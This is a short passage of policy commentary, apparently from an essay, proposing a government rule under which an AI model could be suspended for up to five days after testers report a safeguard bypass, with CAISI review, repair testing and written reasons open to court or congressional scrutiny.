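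The government could have published a rule and still protected its secrets. For example, the rule could let the government suspend a model for up to five days when testers report a bypass, while CAISI checks whether the bypass unlocks abilities that other available models lack. If it does, the model would stay offline until a repair passes a stated test. Otherwise, access would return automatically unless the government gave written reasons that a court or a cleared congressional committee could examine.
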